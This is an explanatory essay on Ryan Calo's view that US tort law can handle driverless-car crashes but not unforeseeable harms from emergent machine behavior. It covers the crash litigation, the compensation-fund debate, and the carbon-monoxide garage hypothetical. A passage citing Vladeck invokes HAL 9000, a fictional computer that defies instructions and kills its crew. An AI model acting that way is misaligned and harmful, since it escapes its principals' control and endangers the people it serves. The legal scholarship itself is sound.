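# Ryan Calo on Legal Liability for Driverless Cars

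## Calo's 2018 essay and the tort law behind it

Ryan Calo is a professor of law at the University of Washington, where he has taught torts since 2012. Tort law is the civil law under which an injured person can sue whoever caused the injury. In the United States, state courts make most of it case by case, and lawyers call this judge-made law common law. Calo studies how the law deals with robots and artificial intelligence. He had been following driverless cars for almost a decade when he published *Is the Law Ready for Driverless Cars?* (2018), a short opinion piece in the magazine of the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional society for computer scientists.

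The abstract reads, in full, "Yes, with one big exception." The "yes" is about crashes. Calo expects American common law to adapt to driverless cars "just fine". He thinks judges will hold a builder liable if a product meant to move people around safely crashes, and that they have handled harder problems. The exception, which he calls "truly baffling", is what courts should do when an autonomous machine causes a category of harm that nobody could have foreseen, such as a car poisoning a sleeping household with carbon monoxide.

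Both claims reflect Calo's view that a new technology troubles the law when it brings a new capability (he uses the word "affordance") that existing legal categories were not designed to cover, not when it merely shifts responsibility, say from a driver to a manufacturer. A collision is a familiar harm even if the defendant is new, but a court has much less to go on when a machine works out its own way to reach a goal and hurts someone in a way no engineer had imagined.

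Calo had been writing about the exception for some years before he wrote the essay. These are the works that matter here:

- 2014: *The Case for a Federal Robotics Commission*, a paper for the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, in which Calo proposes an expert agency to advise on robots.
- 2015: *Robotics and the Lessons of Cyberlaw*, a law review article on how robots differ from the internet and what the differences will mean for the law.
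- 2016: *Robots in American Law*, a study of half a century of court cases involving robots.
- March 2018: *The Courts Can Handle the Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash*, an adaptation of the essay for the online magazine Slate, in the week a self-driving Uber killed a pedestrian in Arizona.
- April 2018: the essay itself.
- 2019: *Commuting to Mars*, a reply to the law professors Kenneth Abraham and Robert Rabin, who want a manufacturers' compensation fund to replace lawsuits over automated vehicles.
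- 2025: *Law and Technology: A Methodical Approach*, a book on how to analyze a new technology as a lawyer, which Calo told UW News (2026) he wrote mainly for newcomers to the field.

The concept behind the "baffling" question comes from Calo's 2014 and 2015 pieces. He calls it emergent behavior, meaning useful behavior that a machine's makers and operators could not predict. His example in the Brookings paper is Kiva Systems, whose robots organize Amazon's warehouses in a way no human would, which is why Amazon bought the company. He avoids the more common word "autonomy" because it suggests that the robot makes a decision, and he sees little to gain from pretending that robots have intentions. In the same paper, Calo warns of "victims without perpetrators", people hurt by robots with no one to take the blame. He used the phrase again in 2018.

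The 2016 study is harder to reconcile with the essay. In it, Calo concludes that "jurists on the whole possess poor, increasingly outdated views about robots" and are badly placed to deal with the new problems robots pose. Two years later, he trusts jurists to handle driverless cars. Both views can be true if a judge can settle an ordinary crash case without understanding much about the robot. How much the judge needs to understand depends on what the injured person has to prove.

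### What an injured pedestrian has to prove

Suppose a manufacturer sells a driverless car to a taxi fleet. The car turns right at a junction and hits a woman on the crosswalk, breaking her hip. She was carrying a large mirror, and the car's software failed to recognize the person behind it. She can sue the manufacturer for negligence and product liability, and her lawyer will probably plead both.

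Negligence is liability for failing to take reasonable care. A plaintiff suing a manufacturer must first show that it owed her a duty, which is easy. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* gives the example of motorists, who owe pedestrians a duty of reasonable care. Manufacturers owe a similar duty to people their products might foreseeably hurt.

She must next prove breach, meaning that the manufacturer fell short of reasonable care. Under *CACI No. 1221. Negligence*, one of the Judicial Council of California's standard jury instructions, jurors weigh what the manufacturer knew or should have known about the likelihood and severity of the harm against the burden of preventing it. What it should have known includes what proper testing would have revealed. So her lawyers will want to know whether the engineers ever tested the car with people carrying large reflective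 objects, how often it failed to detect them, and what a fix would have cost. Breach is the expensive part of her case because answering these questions will take expert witnesses and the company's internal records.

She must then connect the carelessness to the broken hip, and there are two separate links to establish. Cause in fact asks whether the carelessness actually produced the injury. If she had stepped out from behind a truck a yard in front of the bumper, a flawlessly designed car might have hit her too, and the claim would fail. (Jurors in California ask whether the negligence was a "substantial factor" in causing the harm, in the wording of the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 1220. Negligence*.)

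Proximate cause is the requirement that the harm be closely enough connected to the defendant's conduct for liability to be fair. For Calo the main test is foreseeability, meaning whether the defendant could have anticipated the general kind of harm that occurred. Everyone who builds cars knows that cars can hit pedestrians, and that is enough to meet the test even if nobody at the company imagined a woman with a mirror. In a case like hers, the lawyers may hardly argue about proximate cause.

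Last, she must prove damages: the hospital bills, the lost wages, the pain.

An injured person can also sue under product liability, the rules that make sellers and manufacturers answer for injuries from defective products. Courts often apply strict liability in these cases, which doesn't require her to prove carelessness or intent. According to the Congressional Research Service, she must show that the product was defective when the defendant sold it, that she was injured, and that the defect actually and proximately caused the injury. One reason courts give for holding commercial sellers strictly liable is that a business can often bear the loss or insure against it better than its victim can.

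So the plaintiff has to prove a defect instead of a breach. How much that helps her depends on the kind of defect. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the maker's own design. John Villasenor of UCLA gives the example of a company that accidentally ships some of its cars with an early, unfinished version of their software, containing a flaw that the intended release lacks. A person hurt by one of those cars need not show how the mistake happened. Under the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 1201. Strict Liability* (2025), it is enough that the defect was there when the product left the defendant's possession and was a substantial factor in the harm.

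The woman with the mirror, by contrast, has to challenge the design, because every car in the fleet runs the same software, as the company intended. Courts have two main tests for a defective design. One, in the words of the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 1203. Strict Liability* (2025), is whether the product failed to perform "as safely as an ordinary consumer would have expected". She would like that test, since ordinary people expect a car not to run over someone on a crosswalk. The other is whether the design strikes a good balance between risks and benefits. Open Casebook's *Products Liability*, a set of teaching materials, traces this test to negligence doctrine. If the court picks it, she again needs engineers and test records to argue about what a better design would have cost, so "strict" liability for a design can be much less strict than it sounds. A judge with outdated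 ideas about robots could also go wrong when assessing the design, even in an ordinary crash.

Strict product liability applies to a business that sells or otherwise distributes products, as Calo notes in the 2015 article, but a robotaxi company that builds its own cars, keeps them and sells rides has arguably not sold the car to anyone. In *Commuting to Mars*, he expects driverless fleets to work much like this and says that the relationship between an injured consumer and a transport service raises different considerations from traditional product liability. The woman would still have a negligence claim, because that does not depend on a sale.

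Calo's second claim rests on the fact that a plaintiff under strict liability must still prove cause in fact, proximate cause and damages. Even when she need not prove carelessness, he writes, courts require her to show that the defendant could foresee at least the category of harm. Strict liability could save the woman with the mirror years of argument over test records, but it would not help someone whose injury was of a kind no one had thought of.

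### Driver assistance and driverless cars

The example assumed that nobody was driving. If a person is at the wheel of a car with lane keeping and adaptive cruise control, the woman can also sue the driver. These driver-assistance features steer and brake some of the time, but the driver must stay ready to take over and owes her a separate duty of care. A driver who was looking at a phone when the car reached the crosswalk is an ordinary negligent motorist, whatever the software was doing, and the manufacturer will point this out.

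Driver assistance also matters when the injured person is the driver, because a driver who switches the system on has arguably accepted some of the risk. Calo uses this point to distinguish the Tesla driver who died in 2016 with Autopilot engaged from the pedestrian in Arizona, who had not accepted any risk.

For liability purposes, a driverless car is one that drives itself with no human expected to supervise, so the person inside may be watching a film. With no driver to sue, injured people can sue the companies that built, programmed or operate the car instead. In *The Future is Almost Here*, Abraham and Rabin describe the resulting world as one in which "most accidents will be caused by cars, not by drivers".

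The Uber in Arizona falls between the two. Calo calls it a driverless car, but it had a human operator behind the wheel. In Stanford CIS's *'Uber should be shut down'*, Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who specializes in automated driving, listed the operator as a possible defendant, along with Uber, the car's maker and the makers of its components. According to the ABA Journal's *National Pulse*, U.S. law at the time required a human in a self-driving car to be ready to override the system, though the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal agency for vehicle safety, had called for an update in September 2016.

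The distinction was hard to write into a statute. Nevada passed the first driverless car law in 2011, after Google had approached the state, and defined an autonomous vehicle broadly enough to cover any car in which a computer did a driver's job. In an interview with Hendrix (2025), *Ryan Calo Wants to Change the Relationship Between Law and Technology*, Calo recalls that luxury carmakers then realized self-parking and lane correction might oblige them to get special license plates and post a large bond, and the legislature had to start again. The 2013 definition, which Calo quotes in his 2015 article, excludes a list of assistance features unless they let the car drive "without the active control or monitoring of a human operator". Because the definition includes "monitoring", a car that steers itself for an hour still doesn't count as autonomous if someone has to watch it.

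Engineers usually present automation as a scale, and the levels of the Society of Automotive Engineers run from a little help for the driver to no driver needed. Calo thinks this is misleading because a vehicle that needs no human driver is "a qualitatively distinct affordance", not just the top level. His reasons concern parking, car ownership and the school run, but the distinction also applies to liability. Removing the need to watch the road means the driver is no longer a defendant, whereas better lane keeping only changes how often the driver is at fault.

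In 2018 this was still mostly a thought experiment. Calo asked his readers to "imagine a time when driverless cars are wildly popular" and reassured them that "we have time". By September 2026 Waymo, a robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, was running driverless cars in 14 cities (Compton 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). In October it opened the service to anyone with the app in San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa (Waymo 2026, *From the road*), and it expanded again later that month (Lambert 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*). The most detailed figures come from California's regulator. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, counts 1,528,823 driverless Waymo rides in the state in September, about 51,000 a day. Between July and September the cars covered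 33.3 million miles there, nearly half of them with no rider aboard. Waymo reported 201 collisions in California over the same three months, including any contact, however minor.

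## Why Calo thinks courts can handle ordinary crashes

Calo's first reason for leaving ordinary crashes to the courts is that the builder is liable for a product meant to move people safely. In his Communications of the ACM essay, he also relies on the courts' record with machines. American judges have decided that a salvage crew can take exclusive possession of a shipwreck by visiting it with a robot submarine, and that a robot copy of a celebrity can violate the celebrity's right of publicity, which is the right to control the commercial use of one's likeness. Although these cases have little to do with crashes, they show judges using existing law to reach a usable answer about a robot. In April 2018, Calo pointed the Los Angeles Times to more relevant precedent, the many cases on "car safety features and shared responsibility for car accidents".

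Calo concedes that some questions are hard. He leaves it to policymakers to decide how much safer driverless cars must be than human drivers before governments allow them, or even make them compulsory. Courts will have to decide who is liable for a crash that either the person or the car could have prevented.

Calo notes that when a person and a machine share control, courts "avoid questions of machine liability if they can find a human operator". In his example, a court blamed an airplane accident entirely on the airline for balancing the cargo hold badly, despite evidence that the autopilot was on. Courts that do this will decide cases quickly, but sometimes against the wrong party. A person in a self-driving car is easy to name as a defendant, but may have had only two seconds to react after watching the car steer itself for an hour.

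Calo presumes, however, that a company can shift only so much responsibility to owners because they clicked on its terms of service. He also hedges when he contrasts the Tesla driver with the Arizona pedestrian, writing that the driver "seemingly assumed the risk". After the 2016 crash, he said that drivers' awareness of the risk might free Tesla from liability, but that courts would probably hold the company to a higher standard because physical safety was at stake. Gizmodo's *Tesla's Autopilot Driving Mode Is A Legal Nightmare*, which quotes him, adds that the name "autopilot" may lead drivers to think the car needs no help.

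A driver has hardly accepted a risk if the manufacturer misled them about it. In May 2025 Vince Chhabria, a federal judge in California, let a version of this argument go forward in a suit over a driver who died when a Tesla Model S on Autopilot hit a parked fire truck. Chhabria found the name Autopilot "plausibly misleading", according to Electrek's *Tesla settles fatal Autopilot fire truck lawsuit, avoiding jury trial*. So Calo's distinction between drivers and bystanders is less firm, at least where the company has oversold the system.

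Calo dismisses the trolley problem, a philosophers' thought experiment about whether to divert a runaway tram so that it kills one person instead of several. In the driverless version, a car must choose between, say, a child and three elderly people. Calo calls this "a quirky puzzle in search of a dinner party". He objects that it needs a robot so bad at driving that, "unlike you or anyone you know", it must kill someone, yet so sophisticated that it can weigh lives against each other in an instant.

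Calo dismisses the trolley problem a little too quickly. A good driver can still meet a truck coming the wrong way, and engineers do decide in advance how much room a car should leave a cyclist when oncoming traffic is close. But a court would seldom have to solve the trolley problem, because the victim's family's lawyer would ask why the car was going too fast to stop, which is an ordinary question about negligence or design. In a footnote to *Commuting to Mars*, Calo also makes a political objection that the trolley problem obscures how investment in autonomous driving keeps private cars ahead of public transport.

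### Judges with outdated ideas about robots

The cases behind Calo's *Robots in American Law* help show when a judge's poor grasp of robots matters. Calo and his research assistants reviewed hundreds of disputes, in fields from maritime law to tax, and he wrote nine case studies. Some of the courts' reasoning is odd. In 1987 a Maryland court had to decide whether the animatronic puppets at Chuck E. Cheese restaurants triggered a tax on food served with a "performance", and it discussed at length why a robot lacks the necessary spontaneity. In 1958 a customs court distinguished a robot, which represents a human, from a toy that only represents a robot.

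In many other cases, the robot made no difference to the legal issue. In *What the Past of Robotics Law Says About Its Future*, Calo gives the example of a robotic lawnmower that malfunctioned on the set of a Stephen King film and injured a cameraman. The legal issue would have been much the same if a stage light had fallen on him.

A driverless car that runs a red light is like the lawnmower, because the judge needs to know only that the light was red and the car went through it. The 2016 study and the 2018 essay are therefore consistent for crashes where the fault is visible from outside the car. They are much less consistent for disputes over design, such as the case of the woman with the mirror. The essay does not treat such disputes separately.

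Judges may also err in the injured person's favor. Jeffrey Rachlinski and Andrew Wistrich of Cornell tested 933 trial judges for their article *Judging Autonomous Vehicles*. The judges assigned more liability to a self-driving vehicle than to a human-driven one and treated the injuries it caused as more serious, according to the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy. Calo told the Los Angeles Times that people may hold driverless cars to a higher standard if the cars feel as though they have agency. But he claims only that the common law produces "roughly sensible remedies", and courts could meet that standard even if they assigned somewhat too much liability to driverless cars.

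Calo has not always wanted the builder to pay. In 2011 he proposed shielding the makers of open robot platforms, which let users run their own software, from liability for what those users do. This is consistent with the essay because a robotaxi passenger has no say in how the car drives. It is harder to tell which position would apply to a car that ran other people's driving software.

### Abraham and Rabin's compensation fund

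Kenneth Abraham of the University of Virginia and Robert Rabin of Stanford think product liability will fail where Calo's argument is weakest, in proving design defects. A plaintiff often has to show that a "reasonable alternative design" would have avoided the harm. An engineer can point to a safer place for a fuel tank, but has much less to point to in software that learns from data and that the company keeps revising. In *Stanford Law Professor Robert Rabin*, published in Stanford Lawyer, Rabin says the test will become "distinctly unhelpful" and that judges and juries are poorly equipped for such questions.

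Suppose the woman's expert testifies that a system trained on more reflective objects would have recognized her, and the manufacturer's expert replies that the retrained system would have missed more cyclists. Reading the code would not show which expert is right, so someone would have to retrain the system and test it over many miles. A jury would then have to choose between two sets of statistics. Such disputes are a small part of crash litigation today because most crashes involve a careless driver, but they could become the main part once cars have no drivers.

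Abraham and Rabin would therefore take these injuries out of the courts. Under manufacturer enterprise responsibility (MER), manufacturers would pay into a federal fund that would compensate passengers, pedestrians, cyclists and other bystanders for bodily injuries arising from the operation of highly automated vehicles. Claimants would not have to prove a defect. In return, they would lose the right to sue, and the fund would cap their benefits. The fund would not cover injuries caused by an owner's own negligence, such as failing to install software updates, and ordinary insurance would still cover property damage.

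Manufacturers would at first pay according to market share. Later, each would pay according to how often and how badly its vehicles hurt people, to preserve the incentive to build safe cars. The owner's auto insurer would receive claims and pass them to the fund, probably a small division of the Department of Transportation. The federal scheme would preempt, or override, state regulation and tort law. Tort law would continue to apply until the scheme begins, when highly automated vehicles make up 25% of all registered vehicles, though Rabin says the figure is "not set in stone".

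Ellen Bublick, who reviewed the article for Jotwell, likes the plan's practicality but doubts that it is new. Scholars have long argued that an enterprise should bear the risks of the accidents it produces, whatever it makes. She also thinks that MER leaves open the hard question of when to attribute an accident to the automated vehicle and when to the weather or the road.

A crash in Atlanta in October 2026 shows the difficulty. According to Waymo's report to the federal safety agency, reproduced in The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash*, a Waymo stopped to let a pickup truck pass that was heading the wrong way along a one-way street. The truck turned, and its trailer struck the stationary car. The Waymo's passenger went to the hospital with what the company calls alleged minor injuries. A court would look first at the truck driver, but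 under MER the manufacturer's fund might have to pay because the injury happened during a driverless ride.

In his 2019 reply, Calo does not defend the courts on design defects. He calls MER "sensible and well thought out." If juries cannot compare algorithms, he reasons, the problem must extend to other robots, so he wonders why only cars should get a fund. His objections concern timing. He expects fleets to replace much private ownership, while MER assumes that individuals own and insure their cars. He also objects that preemption would stop states from experimenting before anyone knows how people will use the technology. Even workers' compensation, the apparent model for MER, is state law and varies by state.

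Abraham and Rabin answer in *The Future is Almost Here* that waiting is also a choice, because product liability will apply to automated vehicles by default unless someone changes the law. They expect it to work less and less well. They say the 25% trigger already allows years for habits to settle. They see no problem in starting with cars, since Congress and the states have often set up funds for single kinds of injury, including those from childhood vaccines. Their reply to the point about fleets is "so what?", since somebody will still make the vehicles, and if Google turns out to be the dominant party, it can pay into the fund.

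By late 2026, Calo's fleet forecast looks right for driverless cars but premature for cars in general. Waymo's customers pay by the trip instead of owning the cars, and they take tens of thousands of rides a day in California alone. But Americans still own cars, and Tesla sells driver assistance to private buyers. Abraham and Rabin were right that software companies would need other companies' hardware, as the Waymo in Atlanta was a Jaguar.

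Fleets also affect MER more than "so what?" suggests, because the trigger counts registered vehicles. A robotaxi that works all day carries many more people than a car that sits in a driveway, so robotaxis could account for a large share of trips and injuries while remaining a small share of registrations. If the future Calo predicted arrives, MER might start very late or never. Basing the trigger on miles driven would fix that. The objection to preemption is harder to fix, because Abraham and Rabin want a single national fund.

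### What has happened in court

Calo predicted that Uber would settle with the family of the pedestrian killed in Arizona, and it did so within weeks. Prosecutors declined to charge Uber but charged the safety driver with negligent homicide, which fit the pattern Calo had described. In 2023 the driver pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment and received three years' probation.

Juries first heard Tesla's cases in 2023, and Tesla won both trials that year by blaming the person at the wheel or denying that Autopilot was at fault. *Tesla convinces jury its Autopilot wasn't at fault* (Nayak, 2023) describes the first trial over a death, in Riverside, California. A Model 3 had left a freeway and hit a tree, killing the driver, Micah Lee. Two surviving passengers sought $400 million and argued that a manufacturing defect had made the car swerve. Tesla replied that Lee had been drinking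 and that nothing showed Autopilot was on. The jury sided with Tesla on its fourth day of deliberations.

Tesla lost the third trial. In April 2019 George McGee was driving a Model S through Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot engaged when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 miles an hour and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside the SUV, and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. McGee had settled separately and was not a defendant, as Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) explains.

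The jury put compensatory damages at about $129 million, of which Tesla owes roughly a third. Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) gives Tesla's share as $19.5 million to Benavides's estate and $23.1 million to Angulo. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages. Carrier Management (2025) reports that Tesla had turned down a $60 million settlement offer.

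The trial judge, Beth Bloom, upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama. In July, the attorneys general of those states asked the court to throw out the judgment or at least cut the punitive damages to three times net compensatory damages, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. Punitive damages would then be about $128 million if "net" means Tesla's own share. The Washington Legal Foundation, a conservative legal group, argues in *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) that the award has no legal basis because the jury found the driver primarily responsible. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026) lists the appeal as pending. The Chamber and its allies object to any duty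 to adopt safety features that are not standard in the industry.

The verdict supports Calo on bystanders and on the courts' ability to divide fault between a person and a company. It also shows that blaming the human operator has limits, because the jury held Tesla responsible for a third of the harm even though the driver was obviously careless. It is little evidence for or against Abraham and Rabin's objection, because the jurors could compare how Tesla had marketed Autopilot with what the system did, and didn't have to choose between two versions of a neural network. The process was also slow and difficult. The verdict came more than six years after the crash, and Bloom later sanctioned Tesla for "willful" violations after an independent researcher recovered crash data that the company had told the plaintiffs did not exist.

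Most of the other suits ended privately. Uber, Cruise and Tesla settled at least seven cases between them:

- Uber settled with the family in Arizona.
- Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, reportedly paid between $8 million and $12 million to a pedestrian whom one of its cars had dragged in 2023, according to Baller Alert's *Robotaxi Lawsuits*.
- Tesla settled two suits over deaths in California within weeks of the Miami verdict. One was about a month from trial, as Claims Journal's *Tesla Settles Another Fatal Crash Lawsuit Ahead of Jury Trial* (2025) notes.
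- Tesla settled three more in 2026: one over the death of Jeremy Banner, whose car hit a tractor-trailer, which Sri (2026), in *Tesla Settles 2019 Model 3 Autopilot Crash Lawsuit*, reported in March; one over a pedestrian's death in June; and the fire-truck case in September.

None of the seven settlements or three jury verdicts set a precedent, since only appellate rulings bind lower courts. The Eleventh Circuit could set one in Benavides, although Florida's courts would not have to follow its reading of Florida law. The settlements do give Calo some support, because both sides need a rough idea of what a court would do before they can agree on an amount. But they also reflect the companies' wish to keep evidence away from juries, and they do not change the law on design defects.

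Robotaxi companies have another way to stay out of open court. Gino Wilkins, a Cruise employee, was injured while riding in one of its driverless cars as a customer, and he sued for negligence and product liability. In July 2026 the California Court of Appeal sent his case to arbitration, a private process without a jury, because he had pressed a button in the app to continue past a notice of the terms of service. The terms filled about 31 phone screens, and the arbitration clause began on the twelfth, according to LCW's *California Court Enforces Online Arbitration Agreement Where App Gave Users Clear Notice* (2026). The ruling sets a precedent on where a passenger can bring a claim but doesn't decide who was at fault. Calo expected a limit on how much responsibility a company could shift through its terms of service, but Cruise kept this case away from a jury without shifting any.

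In *Get way more money on your Waymo cases*, the plaintiffs' lawyer Cowan (2026) writes that Waymo's terms also send account holders to arbitration. Pedestrians, cyclists and people in other cars can still go to court if they have no Waymo account. Cowan advises their lawyers to plead product defects but to expect an easier time with negligence claims, which can rest on whether the company sent cars out in unsafe conditions, ignored earlier incidents or supervised its remote staff badly. This avoids much of Abraham and Rabin's problem, since a jury can judge those decisions without comparing algorithms. It will not help someone hurt by a software mistake if the company took every reasonable precaution.

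The first ruling on fault in a robotaxi crash will therefore probably come in a case brought by someone outside the car. That case could be the one filed by Jenifer Hanki, a San Francisco cyclist. She alleges that in February 2025 a Waymo passenger opened a door into her path, and that she hit it and was thrown into a second Waymo moving into the bike lane. Her *Complaint for Monetary and Punitive Damages* (2025), which Instalaw filed against Waymo and Alphabet, pleads both negligence and strict product liability. Her allegations were still unproven in October 2026.

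## Harm that nobody could foresee

Cyclists were hitting car doors long before Waymo existed, so Hanki should have little trouble showing proximate cause, whoever was at fault. Calo's exception concerns kinds of injury that have not happened before. He expects them to come from emergent behavior, the useful but unpredictable conduct that he describes most fully in his 2015 article.

Calo borrows his definition of emergence from the writer Steven Johnson, for whom it means simple rules adding up to something complex and useful. Ants are the standard example because each follows simple rules, and together they accomplish tasks that look intelligent. Since the behavior must be useful, a car that swerves at random is malfunctioning rather than showing emergence. Calo's examples include a robotic butler that seemed to try several ways of pulling an Oreo apart, and software that reportedly gave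 Gillette a patentable improvement in toothbrushes. Engineers want emergent behavior because they can set a goal and train the machine instead of writing code for every movement, and because they may get a solution that no person would have thought of.

Lawyers assign blame by asking what a person intended, agreed to or could foresee. If a company sets out to build a machine that is "unpredictable by design", as Calo puts it, it may not have intended, agreed to or been able to foresee the particular harm the machine causes. He mentions a program by the artist Darius Kazemi that buys random items on Amazon, and asks what would happen if it bought Nazi memorabilia in France. Kazemi would have intended a random purchase, but not that particular one.

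Proving control is a separate difficulty. Under the doctrine of res ipsa loquitur, Latin for "the thing speaks for itself", a court can infer carelessness from the accident alone. In the classic case, a barrel rolls out of a warehouse window and hits someone. This doesn't normally happen when a business is careful, and the owner knows far more than the victim about how the barrel got there, so the owner has to explain. But the victim must first show that the defendant had exclusive control over whatever caused the injury. Calo imagines a hospital patient hurt after several robots have shared in the diagnosis and treatment. The manufacturer and various programmers each had some control, but perhaps nobody had exclusive control.

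Casey (2019), in *Robot Ipsa Loquitur*, replies that scholars have overlooked how much a court can infer. A plaintiff can prove fault from circumstantial evidence without finding the faulty line of code, and modern machines keep detailed records of their accidents. His case study is a crash in San Francisco in December 2017. A Cruise car traveling at 12 miles an hour began to change lanes, turned back when a minivan ahead slowed down, and clipped Oscar Nilsson, a motorcyclist who had moved into the gap. The police blamed Nilsson. He sued, alleging that the car itself, rather than the person in the driver's seat, had driven negligently. A record of speeds and positions would help a great deal to settle that dispute, however the software worked.

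Casey's reply suits robotaxis better than the hospital, because a company that writes the software, owns the cars and runs the service has close to exclusive control. The reply also covers only carelessness, so a plaintiff who has proved from the log exactly what a machine did must still show that the harm was of a foreseeable kind.

### The car in the garage

In his Communications of the ACM essay, Calo describes a driverless hybrid with an excellent safety record. Its designers give it the goal of using less fuel and let it experiment with its own systems, provided it obeys the rules of the road and meets its passengers' expectations. About a month after the launch, the software in one car finds that the car runs more efficiently overall if it starts the day with a full battery. In Calo's version in Stanford CIS's *Self-Driving Cars, Thinking Machines Will Test Limits Of Tort Law*, the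 owners forget to plug the car in one evening. The software starts the gasoline engine to charge the battery, the garage fills with exhaust, and everyone in the house dies.

Suppose the relatives sue the manufacturer under strict liability. The engine clearly caused the deaths and nobody disputes the damages, so the only remaining issue is proximate cause. The designers testify that they had thought about collisions and about passengers stranded with an empty tank, but never about carbon monoxide. If the court accepts that no reasonable designer would have thought of it, the relatives lose, and the case produces the "victims without perpetrators" that Calo warns about.

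One response is strict liability, which David Vladeck of Georgetown proposes in *Machines Without Principals* (2014). He sees no need for new rules while people can trace what a machine does back to its human designers. He expects fully autonomous machines to be different, because they will act on information they gather themselves, in situations their makers may not have anticipated. Lawyers usually treat a machine as the agent of some person or company. Vladeck doubts that this will always work, citing HAL 9000, the computer that kills the crew in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. A human agent who defies instructions and acts for his own purposes is no longer anyone's agent, and arguably HAL wasn't either.

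Vladeck's rule would spare the relatives an argument over who made a mistake. But Calo has already assumed strict liability, so the rule would help them only if it also covered kinds of harm that nobody could foresee.

### What the mink case decided

Calo cites a 1954 Washington case to argue that strict liability does not cover harm nobody could foresee. As he tells it, a company that demolishes a building with explosives must pay if the vibrations bring down a nearby parking garage, however careful it was. But the court held that such a company need not pay when mink on a nearby farm react by eating their young. Calo explains that only the damage to the garage is foreseeable.

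The Washington Supreme Court gave a different reason in *Foster v. Preston Mill Co* (1954). The Preston Mill Company was blasting a logging road two and a quarter miles from B. W. Foster's mink ranch during the season when mink give birth, and frightened mothers killed their kittens. After the ranch had lost an estimated 35 or 40 kittens, its manager told the company. The company cut its usual charge from 19 or 20 sticks of explosive to 14 but kept blasting, since a halt of several weeks would have stretched the logging into another season. Foster claimed only for kittens that died after that conversation, when the company already knew what its blasting was doing to the mink. A state statute also required notice before blasting within 1,500 feet of a fur farm at certain times of year, so Washington's legislators had thought of the danger too.

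The judges still took away the $1,953.68 that Foster had won at trial. They decided that frightening mink was not "one of the things which make the activity of blasting ultra-hazardous", unlike flying debris, shaking ground and concussions of the air. They attributed the loss to the "exceedingly nervous disposition of mink" and to Foster's unusual use of his land. They barely relied on foreseeability, although they quoted a rule that limits strict liability to people the blaster "should recognize as likely to be harmed". They also quoted the torts scholar William Prosser, who notes that courts often call this kind of limit proximate cause when it is really a matter of policy. So Calo's label has some support, but his explanation doesn't fit a company that had been warned.

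The relatives in Calo's example would do better under the test the court actually used. Poisonous exhaust is one of the dangers of a gasoline engine. If their lawyers argue that the design is defective because the engine can start unattended in a closed garage, carbon monoxide is the danger that makes it a defect. Blasting and defective products are separate branches of strict liability, so a court would not have to apply the blasting test to a product, but Foster's case would give the manufacturer little help.

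### How to describe the harm

The designers' testimony matters only if the court describes the harm in a way that makes it surprising. Everyone could foresee that "a car kills people", so that description leaves almost no room for Calo's exception. Nobody could foresee that "a learned charging habit poisons a sleeping household", but a court that described every harm so narrowly would also have to say that nobody could foresee a car hitting a woman behind a mirror. Ordinary crash victims would then lose on proximate cause. Calo asks about the general kind of harm, which points to a description in between, such as "exhaust from a car running in a closed garage poisons the people in the house".

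That danger was well known by 2018. In *Deadly Convenience*, a New York Times investigation published a few weeks after Calo's essay, Jeans and De Puy Kamp (2018) counted 28 deaths and 45 injuries since 2006 from keyless cars left running. Drivers had taken the electronic fob indoors, believing the engine was off. The Society of Automotive Engineers recommended audible or visible warnings in January 2011. That year NHTSA proposed a rule that it said would reduce carbon monoxide poisoning and cost the whole industry less than $500,000 a year. Carmakers opposed the rule, and the agency postponed it three times. In Palm Beach County, Florida, firefighters saw so many cases that they started handing out carbon monoxide detectors.

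The Chevrolet Volt, a hybrid recalled three years before Calo published his example, comes even closer to it. NHTSA's *On, but Unattended, Vehicle may cause CO Poisoning* (2015) describes a defect in the 2011 to 2013 models. If a driver got out without switching the car off, the battery could run down until the gasoline engine started itself to recharge it, and the exhaust could poison someone with carbon monoxide. GM recalled about 50,000 of the cars in the United States and knew of two injuries, according to the company statement in Autoblog's *GM recalls 64k 2011-2013 Volts over carbon monoxide fears* (2015). General Motors' bulletin to dealers, *Unintentional Engine Running* (2015), specifically mentions garages and prescribes a software update to limit how long an idle car can stay on.

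The Volt followed its programmers' instructions after a driver forgot to switch it off, whereas Calo's car learns the habit through its own experiments. The harm is the same, although it comes about differently. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, an article in the Journal of Tort Law, predicts that developers of AI agents will use the same defense, calling a harm unforeseeable because the path to it was novel, complex or obscure. It argues that this defense puts responsibility in the wrong place.

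Calo could answer that any example of an unforeseeable harm would have failed, because designers can hardly say that nobody had imagined an accident once a law professor has described it in a magazine for computer scientists. People can recognize an unforeseeable harm only after it happens. That is a fair defense of the category, but it gives his readers little reason to think the category is large.

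### Whether designers should expect surprises

A designer who lets a machine experiment knows that it may do something unexpected. *The Foreseeability of Human–Artificial Intelligence Interactions*, a Texas Law Review note, says that training such software is more like coaching than programming, and that the developer cannot predict how the software will solve problems. One could conclude that the developer has foreseen unexpected behavior and should be liable for whatever harm it causes.

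This argument is too broad. Balkin (2015) points out in *The Path of Robotics Law*, his response to Calo, that some injury at some time is foreseeable whenever anyone introduces a new technology. If that were enough, foreseeability would no longer limit liability. *The Foreseeability Paradox*, a draft from February 2026, takes a more workable approach by asking whether each person involved acted responsibly given what they knew of the system's tendencies. The designers of the hybrid knew it would try out new ways of using its engine. They could have stopped the engine from running for long in a parked car, much as GM did with the Volt, without guessing why the car would charge its battery fully.

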